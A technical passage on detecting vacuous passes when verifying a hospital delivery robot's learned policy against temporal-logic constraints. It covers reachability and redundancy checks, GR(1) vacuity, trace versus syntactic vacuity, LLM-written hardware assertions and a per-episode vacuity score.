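C1, C3, C4, C6 and C8 remain for the third stage, which adds the world model but still no policy. A result at this stage holds for every policy that could run in the model, so the engineer can reuse it for each version the developers train.

The usual world model for a learned policy is a *Markov decision process*. It has states, actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. It also has a distribution over starting states and a labelling, which lists the basic statements that are true in each state, such as *call* or *slow*. As Bacchiani points out, these labels are the only connection between the model and a temporal-logic constraint. A policy gives each action a probability that depends on the state and may also depend on the time step.

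### Three checks that cover every policy

The checker first tests whether any policy can reach the constraint's trigger. It treats the model as a graph, with an arrow from one state to another if some action leads there with a probability above zero. From the possible starting states, it follows the arrows and marks each state it reaches until it finds no new ones. If no marked state has the trigger's label, no policy can reach the trigger. If one does, the path to it is a witness, because a policy that takes the actions along that path has some chance of reaching the trigger. The checker can use the same set of marked states to look up every constraint's trigger, so it only needs to search once.

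The second check is whether every policy satisfies the constraint, meaning that its minimum probability of holding is 1. The checker has to track deadlines to do this, so for C1 it adds a monitor with seven states: no call waiting, a call waiting with 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1 minutes left, and "violated". Combining the monitor with the 646,400 states in the earlier estimate gives about 4.5 million states. If no path leads to a "violated" state, the minimum is 1.

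Constraints with an open-ended "eventually" need a different search, because no finite path violates them. The checker looks for a group of states in which a policy could stay forever without the required response occurring. The result can depend on transition probabilities. If a jammed door opens with probability one half each minute, then G(jammed → F open) has probability 1 under every policy, even though the model allows a behaviour in which the door stays jammed forever.

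The third check is whether any policy can satisfy the constraint at all. The checker works backwards from the end of the episode, where V is 1 if the constraint holds and 0 if it fails. For each earlier step it computes

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

so V(s) is the best probability of success from state s. If the value at the start is 0.93, no policy can meet a threshold of 0.95. Replacing "max" with "min" gives the minimum that the second check needs.

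The three answers together show what kind of constraint the hospital has. The last two rows are extra examples.

| Some policy reaches the trigger | Every policy satisfies it | Some policy always satisfies it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | C1, C3, C4, C8 |
| no | yes | yes | C6 |
| yes | yes | yes | Near a person, the robot stays below 3 metres per second (its motor cannot exceed 2) |
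| yes | no | no | After a call from the annex, the robot arrives within 1 minute (the drive takes at least 3) |

C8 is in the first row because the candidate policy rules out its trigger but the model does not. Bacchiani also measures intermediate cases with an "environmental floor", the lowest degree of vacuity among policies that succeed often enough.

Facts about the building can also make a constraint redundant when logic alone does not. Suppose a constraint requires the robot to be quiet on the maternity ward, and in the model there is always a person on that ward. C3 and C4 then guarantee that the robot is quiet there in every behaviour of the model. The checker finds such cases by searching the model for a behaviour that satisfies the other constraints but violates the one being checked. If none exists, the constraint is redundant. *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State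 Reactive Synthesis* (2024) uses the same idea when generating controllers. In one of its examples, the rest of the specification already ensures that a variable eventually exceeds 10,000, so requiring this is vacuous and the tool can simplify the problem.

### The fire service's constraint

C6 requires the exit to be clear within one minute of a fire alarm. No state in the hospital's model has the label *alarm*, so the search marks every reachable state without finding the trigger. The monitor for C6 never leaves its first state, and the minimum probability of satisfying C6 is 1. Every policy therefore satisfies C6, including one that keeps the robot parked in the fire exit all day.

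A strict checker would not run C6, because it contains a symbol that the model doesn't define. A checker that instead treats the symbol as "false" reports C6 as proved.

Suppose the modeller adds an alarm that can start at any minute with some small probability. Recording whether the alarm is on doubles the model to 1,292,800 states. The robot's actions don't affect the alarm, so an alarm can occur under every policy. The first check gives this result however small the probability is.

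C6 now separates good policies from bad ones. Suppose one route goes through the exit corridor and blocks the exit for three minutes per trip. An alarm in the first or second minute violates C6 because the exit is still blocked a minute later, but an alarm in the third minute does not. A policy that makes 20 such trips a day has 40 bad minutes out of 1,440, so an alarm at a random time has a 2.8% chance of causing a violation. A policy that always takes another route satisfies C6.

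The new event can also change other results. If the lifts stop during an alarm, the robot may be unable to answer a call on another floor within five minutes, so C1 may become impossible to guarantee. The nurses and the fire service would then have to agree on an exception.

### Impossible hazards and omitted hazards

If the hospital had only one floor, a constraint about stairs would also have an unreachable trigger. The checker would give the same result for it as for C6, the fire alarm constraint. The stairs constraint would be harmless because the building would have no stairs, but C6 reveals a gap in the model because the modeller left out fire alarms. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that verification engineers do not regard every vacuity they find as a problem.

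No algorithm can tell from the model alone whether a trigger is really impossible or the model wrongly excludes it, but the checker can narrow down what a person has to decide. If no state has the trigger's label, a person needs to find out whether the event can occur in the building. If some states have the label but no path leads to them, the checker can search backwards from them and list the transitions that the model rules out. A person can then judge whether each was ruled out for a good reason. The lack of stairs in a building is a good reason to rule out a transition, but the fact that nobody leaves beds in the east corridor is only a habit, which could change.

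Whether a result carries over to the real hospital depends on how the model's behaviours relate to the real ones:

| | Trigger unreachable in the model | Trigger reachable in the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model includes every real behaviour | Unreachable in the hospital | Possibly unreachable in the hospital |
| The model includes only real behaviours | Possibly reachable in the hospital | Reachable in the hospital |

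Most models fit neither row, because they leave out some real events and allow some impossible ones. To get closer to the first row, the modeller can let doors, people and calls change at any time unless there is a firm reason they cannot. The model will then contain some triggers that never occur in practice, so the hospital will verify a few constraints it could have dropped, but this is safer than dropping constraints it needs.

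Estimated probabilities need the same care. If engineers watch the east corridor for 10,000 minutes and never see it blocked, the model might assign a blockage zero probability, which removes the arrow from the graph. But if the minutes are independent, the 95% upper limit on that probability is about 0.0003. An *interval* Markov decision process gives each transition a range of probabilities, so the modeller can use 0 to 0.0003 and keep the arrow in the graph, because its probability could be above zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that automatic checks can handle fairly rich temporal constraints on large models of this kind. In a world model learned from data, too, a missing transition may only mean that nobody recorded one.

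### Contradictory assumptions about the environment

Engineers often describe an environment with formulas, called *environment assumptions*, instead of listing its states. The verifier then tries to prove A → C, where A joins the assumptions with "and" and C is a constraint. If the assumptions contradict each other, A is false of every behaviour, so A → C is true for any C. The verifier would therefore pass both "the robot is always docked" and "the robot is never docked".

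Assumptions can also conflict vacuously, which is harder to notice. Suppose one engineer writes that the lift works whenever it is night, and another writes that it is off for maintenance whenever it is night. Both assumptions can hold only if night never comes, so every constraint about the night passes vacuously. If a third engineer adds that night keeps returning, the assumptions contradict each other outright and every constraint passes.

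Three tests find these faults:

1. Check that some behaviour satisfies all the assumptions together.
2. For each constraint, check that some behaviour satisfies all the assumptions and contains the trigger.
3. Ask the verifier to prove "false". If it succeeds, the model has no behaviours.

The second test would catch the conflict about the lift before anyone added the third assumption. The third test is worth running even after the first has passed because it uses the same files and settings as the real proofs, so it also catches mistakes in loading the model.

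Certora, which makes a verifier for blockchain programs, automates the third test. Its tool adds "assert false" to the end of each rule, and if the verifier still reports success, no input reaches the end. Certora's *Checking Specifications* describes a rule whose precondition calls a function with an input that the program always rejects, so the rule has no starting state. Certora notes that vacuity in real projects often comes from a combination of requirements, so reading the assumptions one at a time may not reveal it. An unsatisfiable core of the assumptions shows which ones conflict.

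Writing the model as a Markov decision process prevents a direct contradiction, because the probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1. But a program that builds the model from formulas can produce states with no successor, and a tool may then ignore every behaviour that reaches them. The engineer should check that every reachable state has a successor, except states that end an episode.

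### Vacuity in GR(1) specifications

*Reactive synthesis* generates a controller from a specification. Tools for it often use Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1), a restricted form of LTL with efficient algorithms. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives the general form of a GR(1) specification as an implication from assumptions about the environment to guarantees, which are constraints on the controller. Both the assumptions and the guarantees consist of statements about the start, statements G p that p holds at every step, and statements GF p that p keeps occurring forever. A specification is *realizable* if some controller can meet the guarantees in every environment that satisfies the assumptions.

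Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, adapted inherent vacuity to this form. They look for vacuous assumptions and guarantees, which they call elements, and for vacuous values in a variable's range. For example, if a battery gauge has a declared range of 0 to 200 but an assumption keeps it at or below 100, the values above 100 are vacuous. Their tool tests for vacuity using LTL satisfiability checks, then finds a *vacuity core*, a small group of elements that causes the vacuity. Vacuities were common in the benchmark specifications they tested, and removing vacuous elements could greatly reduce synthesis time.

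A small specification for a three-floor lift, taken from that work, shows how such redundancy arises. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) uses it as the main example. Three of the specification's nine guarantees, such as GF(floor = 1), require the lift to keep visiting each floor. Another three, such as GF(button1 → floor = 1), require it to answer each button. The implication in GF(button1 → floor = 1) is true whenever the lift is on floor 1, so GF(floor = 1) entails it. The same holds for the other two floors, so all three button guarantees are redundant.

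A tool can find a vacuity core by removing elements one at a time, as with an unsatisfiable core. A faster method splits the set into parts and tries to discard whole parts at once. The 2021 paper also presents Punch, an algorithm that finds every core and can be used for vacuity. Suppose an engineer runs it on C5 while C9 is still in the hospital's set:

1. Punch finds a first core, say C3 and C4.
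2. It removes C4 from the full set. The rest no longer entails C5, so C4 belongs to every core.
3. It puts C4 back and removes C3. The rest still entails C5, so Punch searches again without C3 and finds C9 and C4.

The method of Barnat and colleagues works through combinations of constraints, while Punch uses each core to decide where to search next. The number of cores can still grow exponentially.

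The 2021 paper is mainly about specifications that no controller can meet. Looking for them applies the third check to a whole set of constraints. The lift specification is one example. It requires the lift to start on floor 1, never to move up unless somebody has pressed a button, and to keep visiting floor 2. If nobody ever presses a button, the lift can't meet all three guarantees. Maoz and Shalom found six sets of conflicting guarantees like this one, called cores. The rule about moving up is in all six, so an engineer who wants to fix the specification by changing only one guarantee has to change that one. One core includes a redundant button guarantee, so deleting the redundant guarantees first would leave five cores to read.

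The result can differ when the same lift is modelled as a Markov decision process. GR(1) synthesis has to allow for an environment in which nobody ever presses a button. If the Markov decision process has a fixed, nonzero chance of each button being pressed every minute, requests keep coming with probability 1, and a policy can meet all nine guarantees. The engineer therefore has to know which kind of environment a "no policy can satisfy this" result applies to.

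### Controllers that break the assumptions

Consistent assumptions can still let a controller pass without doing its job. Suppose the hospital assumes that anyone in the robot's way steps aside within two minutes. A robot that traps a person in a doorway makes this assumption false, and under the plain implication the robot then has no obligations. Researchers call a specification that allows this *non-well-separated*. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) found that the problem was common in a set of 79 specifications. Their tool shows how a controller can force the violation and finds a minimal set of assumptions that makes it possible.

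GR(1) synthesis blocks some of these strategies because the controller must keep its step-by-step guarantees at least until the environment breaks one of its step-by-step assumptions, as *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) explains. This requirement does not help once the controller has forced such a violation. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert go further in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* and generate controllers that never prevent the environment from meeting its assumptions.

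Non-well-separation is easy to introduce. Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023), in *Using Reactive Synthesis*, followed 20 students who worked in pairs and wrote 88 specifications for robots and traffic lights. Six of the ten teams reported it. One team had a realizable specification, but its controller met none of the guarantees when they ran it. Another team assumed that a robot's engine problem would disappear as soon as the robot reached its base. The environment has to choose its next values before the robot moves, so it could not time the end of the problem to match the robot's arrival. The team fixed the specification by letting the problem end one step later.

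Some assumptions are merely unnecessary. Shalom and Maoz (2023), in *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability*, found that these are very common in benchmarks. Removing them nearly always reduced total synthesis time, and the resulting controllers met their guarantees in more environments. For the hospital, removing an assumption that a proof doesn't need means one fewer fact about the building has to be right.

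### Limits on expected cost

Some constraints limit an average instead of applying to every behaviour. The hospital might limit the expected amount of contact with patients, or the expected noise. To test whether one of these limits is redundant, the checker finds the highest average that the limited quantity can reach while the other quantities stay within their limits. If that average is within the limit being tested, the limit is redundant.

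In a Markov decision process, this calculation is a *linear program*, which means maximising a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. The variable y(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s during an episode. For an episode of fixed length, each state also records the time. Visits to a state must equal starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere:

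Σₐ y(s′, a) = start(s′) + Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) · y(s, a)

Every policy gives non-negative values of y that satisfy these equations, and any such values come from some policy. Each expected cost is a sum of terms c(s, a) · y(s, a), where c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, so the limits are linear too. The checker solves one linear program per limit. Fast algorithms exist for this, although a large world model can produce millions of variables.

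A simple case needs only one number. Let x be the share of trips that go through the ward, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the policy can choose any value. Contact costs 3x and must be at most 1.5, so x can be at most 0.5. Noise is 1 + x, so within the contact limit it peaks at 1.5. The result depends on the noise limit:

| Noise limit | Result |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | Every policy meets it, because noise never exceeds 2 |
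| 1.8 | Redundant, because the contact limit keeps noise at or below 1.5 |
| 1.4 | Needed, because it lowers the maximum x to 0.4 |
| 0.9 | No policy can meet it, because noise is at least 1 |

With a noise limit of 1.4, contact peaks at 1.2, so the contact limit becomes redundant instead. With a noise limit of exactly 1.5, each constraint makes the other redundant, so the hospital can delete only one of them, as with C3 and C9.

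A short calculation shows why the noise limit of 1.8 is redundant. Noise equals 1 plus a third of the contact cost, which is at most 1.5, so noise can't exceed 1.5. For larger problems, a linear-program solver can supply the multipliers, such as the one third here, and anyone can check the arithmetic without running the solver again.

This kind of redundancy depends on the limits and on the world model's estimates. If the hospital raises the contact limit above 2.4, x can exceed 0.8 and noise can exceed 1.8, so the hospital needs the noise limit of 1.8 again. The same happens if new measurements show that contact is only 1.5x, because the contact limit would then allow every trip to go through the ward and noise could reach 2.

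## Detecting vacuous passes when a policy is model-checked

C1, C3, C4 and C8 reach the last stage, along with C6 if the modeller has added fire alarms. The developers supply a candidate policy, and the verifier proves that it satisfies all these constraints. C8, the porters' constraint, passes only because this policy always avoids the corridor that can be blocked.

The earlier stages could not have found this, because a constraint can be vacuous only in a model that satisfies it, and the world model alone does not satisfy C8. The checker now takes the graph from the third stage, keeps only the arrows for actions that the candidate policy might choose, and marks the reachable states again. No marked state has the label *blocked*.

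This works only if the policy rules some actions out. Many learned policies pick actions at random, giving every action at least a tiny probability. Because such a policy removes no arrows, the robot might enter the corridor and fail to retreat, so C8 fails instead of passing vacuously. An engineer can verify the version that always takes the most probable action, but the result covers only that version.

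### Replacing one part at a time

Searching for the trigger is enough to catch C8, but other parts of a constraint can be idle too. The standard test covers them all:

1. Model-check the constraint under the policy. If it fails, stop and study the counterexample.
2. Pick a part and count the negations above it, reading p → q as ¬p ∨ q. An even number makes the part positive and an odd number makes it negative.
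3. Replace the part with "false" if it is positive or "true" if it is negative, and simplify.
4. Model-check the new formula under the same policy.
5. If the new formula passes, the part had no effect. If it fails, keep the counterexample, which satisfies the original constraint but not the stronger one. It is a witness that the part matters.
6. Repeat for the other parts.

Written without the implication arrow, C8 is G(¬blocked ∨ F≤2 retreat). No negation applies to *retreat*, so the checker replaces *retreat* with "false". F≤2 false never holds, so the formula simplifies to G¬blocked, which means the robot never finds its corridor blocked. The candidate policy satisfies G¬blocked, so *retreat* had no effect on the original pass.

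The checker then tests *blocked*, which has one negation above it. Replacing it with "true" gives G F≤2 retreat, which requires a retreat within two minutes after every moment of the day. The policy violates this formula on its first ordinary trip.

| Constraint | Replacement | New formula | Result under the candidate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C8 | *retreat* by "false" | G¬blocked | Passes, so *retreat* is idle |
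| C8 | *blocked* by "true" | G F≤2 retreat | Fails on an ordinary trip |
| C1 | *arrive* by "false" | G¬call | Fails when the robot answers a call |
| C1 | *call* by "true" | G F≤5 arrive | Fails when the robot parks for ten minutes |
| C3 | *slow* by "false" | G¬person | Fails when the robot passes someone slowly |
| C3 | *person* by "true" | G slow | Fails when the robot speeds along an empty corridor |

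The results can change with the next policy. Suppose the developers train a robot that tours the wards continuously and arrives at one every four minutes. G F≤5 arrive now passes, so *call* is idle in C1. Calls still come in, and a search for the trigger would find them, but the robot satisfies C1 without responding to them. The test has exposed a weakness in the formula, which is that *arrive* doesn't require the robot to reach the ward that called.

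### From antecedent failure to every part of the formula

Engineers first studied the simplest kind of vacuity, *antecedent failure*, in which the trigger of an "always, if p then q" constraint never occurs in the model. Beatty and Bryant described it in 1994, according to Gurfinkel and Chechik's *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010). Ben-David and colleagues later extended the idea to *temporal antecedent failure*, for triggers that take several steps to complete. For example, suppose a constraint applies when a robot finds its corridor blocked at two steps in a row. If the policy turns the robot away after one blocked step, the robot may meet many obstructions without ever completing the trigger.

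In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa first formalized the general idea that any part of a formula may have no effect on whether the formula passes. They published a fuller version in 2001. Their algorithm handles a restricted class of formulas and replaces one part of each, so it needs only one extra run of the model checker. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, by Kupferman and Vardi, extended the test to every part of a formula and to a much larger logic that includes LTL. A constraint with n parts then needs up to n extra runs, each about as hard as the original check.

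Purandare and Somenzi (2002), in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, showed that the extra runs can find problems the IBM test misses. Their formulas are in computation tree logic (CTL), which can also express that some future is possible. In one example, a circuit that multiplies numbers, the IBM test found no problems because it replaces the response and the triggers of the circuit's constraints occur in the first clock cycle. One constraint requires a valid output whenever an operation starts with two valid inputs. Purandare and Somenzi replaced each of its basic statements in turn, and the constraint still passed after 20 of the 24 replacements. From these passes they learned that the model of the circuit's surroundings never set one of the circuit's inputs, that an overflow could corrupt part of the result, and that the output was always valid, which made the trigger unnecessary.

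The best-known figure for how often vacuity occurs comes from the IBM group. Gurfinkel and Chechik quote its report that "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always point to a real problem. The figure summarizes several years' experience, and the quoted passage gives no count of specifications or designs. It also applies to first runs, when models and constraints contain the most mistakes, so it is unlikely to hold for a hospital's tenth policy.

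Purandare and Somenzi checked 588 formulas on 88 models. Of the 470 formulas that passed, 100 (21%) had at least one idle part. The similarity to IBM's figure is probably a coincidence, since Purandare and Somenzi used existing benchmark models and a more thorough test. IBM's algorithm could handle 411 of the 588 formulas and found 34 vacuous passes among them.

Idle parts also cluster in a few models. Purandare and Somenzi tried 2,880 replacements across 88 models. Of these, 547 passed, including 459 in just nine models. One wrong assumption in a model can make many parts idle, so an engineer who receives a long list of idle parts should look for a common cause before reading them one by one.

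### Parts that occur more than once

When a part occurs both positively and negatively, replacing it with "true" or "false" is not enough to show that the part is idle. Suppose the hospital adds G(docked → X docked), which requires the robot to stay docked once it has docked. Replacing both occurrences of *docked* with "true", or both with "false", gives a formula that always holds on infinite behaviours. A checker that tried only these two values would report *docked* as idle under every policy, even though the constraint restricts the robot.

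Armoni, Fix and colleagues (2003), in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, compared three definitions of a part that has no effect:

- **Syntactic vacuity:** the constraint still passes whatever formula replaces the part.
- **Structure vacuity:** it still passes if the part is replaced by a new statement x that is true in any chosen set of the model's states.
- **Trace vacuity:** it still passes however x varies over time, even if x is true on one visit to a state and false on the next.

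The syntactic and trace definitions can disagree even on a very simple policy. Suppose the robot stays in its dock all day, and the model has a single state, labelled *docked*, with an arrow back to itself. G(docked → X docked) passes. In this model, every LTL formula is either true at all steps or false at all steps, so no replacement formula can make the constraint fail, and *docked* is idle under the syntactic definition. It is not idle under the trace definition, because x could be true at one step and false at the next, which violates G(x → X x).

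Suppose the modeller draws the same behaviour as two alternating states, both labelled *docked*, or adds a lamp that blinks on and off in the dock.

| Definition | One state | Two identical states | With a blinking lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Idle | Idle | Not idle |
| Structure | Idle | Not idle | Not idle |
| Trace | Not idle | Not idle | Not idle |

The lamp is unrelated to docking, but adding it changes the syntactic verdict because *lamp* is now an available replacement, and G(lamp → X lamp) fails. Splitting a state in two changes the structure verdict, although the robot behaves exactly as before. Only the trace verdict is the same in all three models, and Armoni and colleagues recommend the trace definition.

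Gurfinkel and Chechik found that trace vacuity has similar problems in logics such as CTL, which describe branching futures. Their alternative, *bisimulation vacuity*, requires the part to be idle in every model with the same branching behaviour. The two definitions are equivalent for LTL, so a hospital that writes its constraints in LTL can use the trace definition.

The trace definition is also easy to compute. The checker adds a new variable x to the model, lets it change freely at every step, replaces the part with x, and runs one model check. This doubles the number of states, but a *symbolic* checker, which represents sets of states as formulas, only has to handle one more variable. By contrast, Armoni and colleagues proved that checking structure vacuity is coNP-complete in the size of the model, which they consider completely impractical. Gurfinkel and Chechik proved that checking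 bisimulation vacuity in full CTL takes exponential time in the worst case.

The choice of definition doesn't affect C1, C3, C4 or C8, because the definitions all agree when a part occurs only once. It matters when the same statement appears in both the trigger and the response, or when a constraint contains "if and only if". Even then, engineers should also test each occurrence separately, as Armoni and colleagues advise. For the robot that never leaves its dock, replacing only the first *docked* with "true" gives G X docked, which passes. The trigger is therefore idle by every definition, and the engineer learns that the robot never moves.

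### What the test costs

Purandare and Somenzi reduced the computation by checking a formula and all its replacements in a single pass. Their method works up from the smallest parts of the formula, recording the states that satisfy each one. If a replacement makes a part harder to satisfy, the states that satisfy it are a subset of the original set, so the checker can use one result as a starting point for the other. In most of their experiments, the thorough test took about as long as plain model checking, and occasionally it was faster. They plot the times but give no average. In the worst case, the work still grows with the square of the formula's length.

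Armoni and colleagues measured higher overhead on real processor designs at Intel. They checked the replacements with an exhaustive model checker and, separately, with a *bounded* one, which looks only for counterexamples up to a certain length.

| Property | Replacements | Plain check | Replacements, exhaustive | Ratio | Replacements, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| check internal sig | 5 | 1,936 s | 2,051 s | 1.1 | 2 s |
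| lsd indication | 17 | 1,699 s | 2,265 s | 1.3 | over 8 hours |
| directive | 4 | 611 s | 16,132 s | 26.4 | 25 s |
| forbidden start | 2 | 532 s | 1,859 s | 3.5 | 22 s |
| nested start | 22 | 737 s | 11,017 s | 14.9 | over 8 hours |
| pilot session | 129 | 5,429 s | timed out at 67,126 s | over 12 | over 8 hours |
| new code | 31 | 1,265 s | 1,765 s | 1.4 | over 8 hours |

The number of replacements does not reliably predict the running time. Four replacements for "directive" took four and a half hours, while 31 for "new code" took half an hour. Running the original property and its replacements together sometimes saved time, and cut the total for "directive" to about two hours.

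The bounded checker was far faster on "directive" and "forbidden start", which have no idle parts. Every replacement fails for such properties, and one short counterexample is enough to show each failure. A bounded search cannot normally prove that a replacement passes, so it kept running on properties with idle parts. For "lsd indication" and "new code", the replacements it had not refuted after eight hours were exactly those of idle parts.

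An engineer can therefore start with a short bounded search and use the exhaustive checker only for whatever remains. With a policy, the engineer can look through simulated episodes first, which takes even less work. A single episode in which the robot finds its corridor blocked refutes G¬blocked and shows that *retreat* matters, provided the simulator and the world model agree.

Some replacements are unnecessary. In C8, replacing *retreat* with "false" and replacing the whole of F≤2 retreat with "false" give the same formula, so one run covers both. Armoni and colleagues list the operators that allow this shortcut. They also test larger parts first, and if a part has no effect, they skip everything inside it. This makes the report easier to read, because the user sees "the response has no effect" instead of a list of the symbols inside the response.

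Engineers at Intel usually tested every part of every property that passed. The test was most useful when they had accidentally removed something important while simplifying a design or adding assumptions to make model checking feasible. World models for learned policies need the same kind of simplification, so they are likely to have similar faults.

### Several constraints or several parts at once

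Testing one part of one constraint at a time misses some information. Chockler and Strichman addressed this in work that culminated in *Before and After Vacuity* (2009). Gurfinkel and Chechik summarise that work as a study of vacuity between several properties, which can be checked without a model, and of *mutual vacuity*, which concerns several parts of one formula at once.

An engineer can detect some vacuity without a model. Suppose the hospital's night staff ask for G(person ∧ slow → quiet), so that the robot is quiet when it is near a person and slow. This does not follow from C3, which only makes the robot slow near people. But together the two constraints entail G(person → quiet), which is the night staff's constraint with *slow* replaced by "true". *Slow* will therefore be idle in their constraint under every policy that passes C3. A satisfiability check on the formulas finds this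 before anyone trains a policy, whereas a redundancy check would report both constraints as necessary.

Mutual vacuity matters after a pass. Suppose a constraint requires the robot to be slow or quiet near people, G(person → slow ∨ quiet), and the candidate policy makes it both. The constraint still passes if either *slow* or *quiet* is replaced with "false", but replacing both leaves G¬person, which fails. A report that lists *slow* and *quiet* as individually idle is correct, but an engineer who removed both would be left with a constraint that forbids the robot from meeting anybody. C3 and C9 posed the same risk in the redundancy check.

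The useful result is therefore the largest group of parts that can be idle together. A formula with ten parts has 1,023 possible groups, too many to test separately when each model check takes a lot of computation. Gurfinkel and Chechik's earlier paper *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* (2004) avoids separate runs by using a *multi-valued* model checker, which can return values besides "true" and "false". Each value records which parts are idle, alone or together, so one run finds every case.

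### Hardware assertions written by language models

Engineers check circuits against *assertions*, which are constraints written in a hardware language such as SystemVerilog. Language models now write many assertions in research systems, which differ in how they detect vacuity.

*Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for bugs a circuit's ordinary tests miss. One language model compares recorded signals from passing tests with the written specification and reports apparent contradictions. Another turns the reports into assertions, and JasperGold, a commercial model checker, tries to prove each one. JasperGold also searches for a reachable state in which the assertion's trigger holds, and a proof counts only if this search succeeds. The search is equivalent to checking the assertion with its response replaced by "false", because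 it succeeds exactly when the resulting formula, G¬trigger, fails.

They inserted 564 bugs into four components of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. Sixty-eight of these bugs changed the circuit's behaviour during the tests without causing any test to fail. For 41 of them, the system produced an assertion that failed on the faulty circuit and that JasperGold proved on the original, where the assertion's trigger was reachable. Requiring a reachable trigger excludes assertions that apply only in situations the bug makes possible. This check would not reveal an idle trigger, like the one in the multiplier, because it tests only whether the trigger can occur.

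Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues (2025), in *LASA*, give the language model nine theorems from the vacuity literature and ask it to judge by them whether each generated property is vacuous. Several of the theorems only describe how hard some problem is to compute, so no property could satisfy or violate them. The paper's text and the prompt are also inconsistent. In the text, a property that violates one of the theorems is vacuous, but in the prompt, a property must fail at least one vacuity condition to count as non-vacuous.

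Across eight circuits, this step discarded 20 of 377 properties (5%). Ankireddy and colleagues do not report checking these verdicts with a formal tool, so it is unknown how many of the 20 discarded and 357 kept properties were misjudged. Their printed example requires a counter above 1 to decrease by one at the next clock cycle. They call this property potentially vacuous because the counter might be stuck at 0 or 1. JasperGold, which they already use at a later step, could have determined whether the circuit can reach a state where the counter is above 1.

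They used GPT-4o, and current models would probably judge better. A language model could help pick out suspicious assertions before the design is finished, or explain an idle part to the assertion's author. But when a design and a model checker are available, there is little reason to rely on the language model's judgment, because the search for the trigger gives a definite answer whenever it finishes.

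*Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) describes a system that tests assertions by changing the circuit rather than the assertions. Each round, the system inserts 20 small faults, excludes those that do not produce a meaningful circuit, and counts how many of the rest the assertions detect. If they detect fewer than 85%, the system gives the undetected faults to the language model, which strengthens the assertions. On six of seven designs, the final assertions detected between 90% and 100% of the faults counted.

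For the seventh, a memory controller, the rate stayed at 36.8% after four rounds. Some of the faults changed only internal timing and had no visible effect within the clock cycles the proof covered, so better assertions would not have caught them. A low score can therefore come from the choice of faults.

The same method would expose C8, which still passes if the developers alter the candidate policy so that the robot never retreats from anything. The method can also find constraints that are too weak but not vacuous. If the fire service had written "60 minutes" instead of "1 minute", the exit's condition would still matter in a model with alarms, but a policy that blocks the exit for three minutes after an alarm would pass.

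### Odd witnesses and intended vacuity

One behaviour is enough to make a pass non-vacuous. Suppose a new policy uses the porters' corridor only when both lifts fail, which happens once in a million episodes, and then retreats correctly if it finds the corridor blocked. G¬blocked now fails, so *retreat* counts as having an effect. The verifier has proved that the robot retreats in those rare episodes, but the test gives this policy the same verdict as one that meets an obstruction every day. To tell the two policies apart, we need the probability of reaching the trigger.

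A witness can also result from the model's initial state. The multiplier's triggers occurred in the first clock cycle of every run, so it passed the IBM test even though most parts of one constraint had no effect. If the hospital's model allows episodes to begin with the robot facing an obstruction, C8 will look well tested even if the policy never drives the robot to one. The engineer should read the witness and check that the policy's own choices led to the trigger.

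Large world models often have to be *abstracted*, for example by merging similar states, which can add behaviours that the original did not have. A trigger that is unreachable in the abstract model is also unreachable in the original, and Gurfinkel and Chechik proved that a "vacuous" verdict for an LTL constraint carries over too. A "non-vacuous" verdict may not, because its witness may be one of the added behaviours, so the engineer should replay the witness in the original model.

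Some vacuous passes are harmless. Purandare and Somenzi give an example from the dining philosophers, a standard problem in which neighbours at a round table share chopsticks. Their constraint requires that no two neighbours hold the same chopstick. It refers to whether each philosopher holds the left chopstick, the right one, both or neither, which the model stores as two yes-or-no values. Only one of these values matters for any given chopstick, so the test reports the other as idle. Dropping the idle value gives a shorter, equivalent constraint that is often harder to read. In their results, 40 of the 547 passing replacements come from a dining philosophers model, and most of those are probably of this kind.

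C8's vacuous pass may also be harmless if the developers trained the robot to avoid the corridor because it is often blocked. But if the robot avoids the corridor only because the training simulator never included a delivery there, the first such delivery in the real hospital could lead to a situation that nobody has tested. G¬blocked passes in both cases, so someone has to find out why the policy avoids the corridor.

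## Measuring vacuity in learned policies

If the policy or its environment is stochastic, it is more useful to measure the share of episodes in which C8, the porters' constraint, matters than to give a yes-or-no verdict. The verdict does not show how often the constraint matters.

### Two equally successful paths

Bacchiani builds such a measure around an example from FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes. Two squares on the grid have the labels *act* and *reset*, and the agent has to satisfy this formula:

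F goal ∧ G¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

The last clause requires an agent that steps on *act* to step on *reset* later. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses *act* and then *reset*, and the other avoids *act* entirely. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward, so the usual measures of a trained policy, its constraint satisfaction rate and its reward, are identical for the two paths.

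Replacing *reset* with "false" distinguishes the two paths. The last clause becomes G¬act, which forbids the agent from stepping on *act*. The path that avoids *act* still satisfies the formula, so *reset* had no effect on whether it passed. The other path now fails, which shows that it satisfied the original formula only because it visited *reset*.

### The vacuity score

Bacchiani applies the same replacement to each episode that satisfies the formula. If the episode fails the stricter formula, the replaced part mattered in that episode. The *conditional vacuity score* of the part is

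V = 1 − P(the part mattered | the episode satisfied the formula)

A score of 0 means the part mattered in every successful episode, and a score of 1 means it mattered in none of them. If no episode satisfies the formula, the score is undefined.

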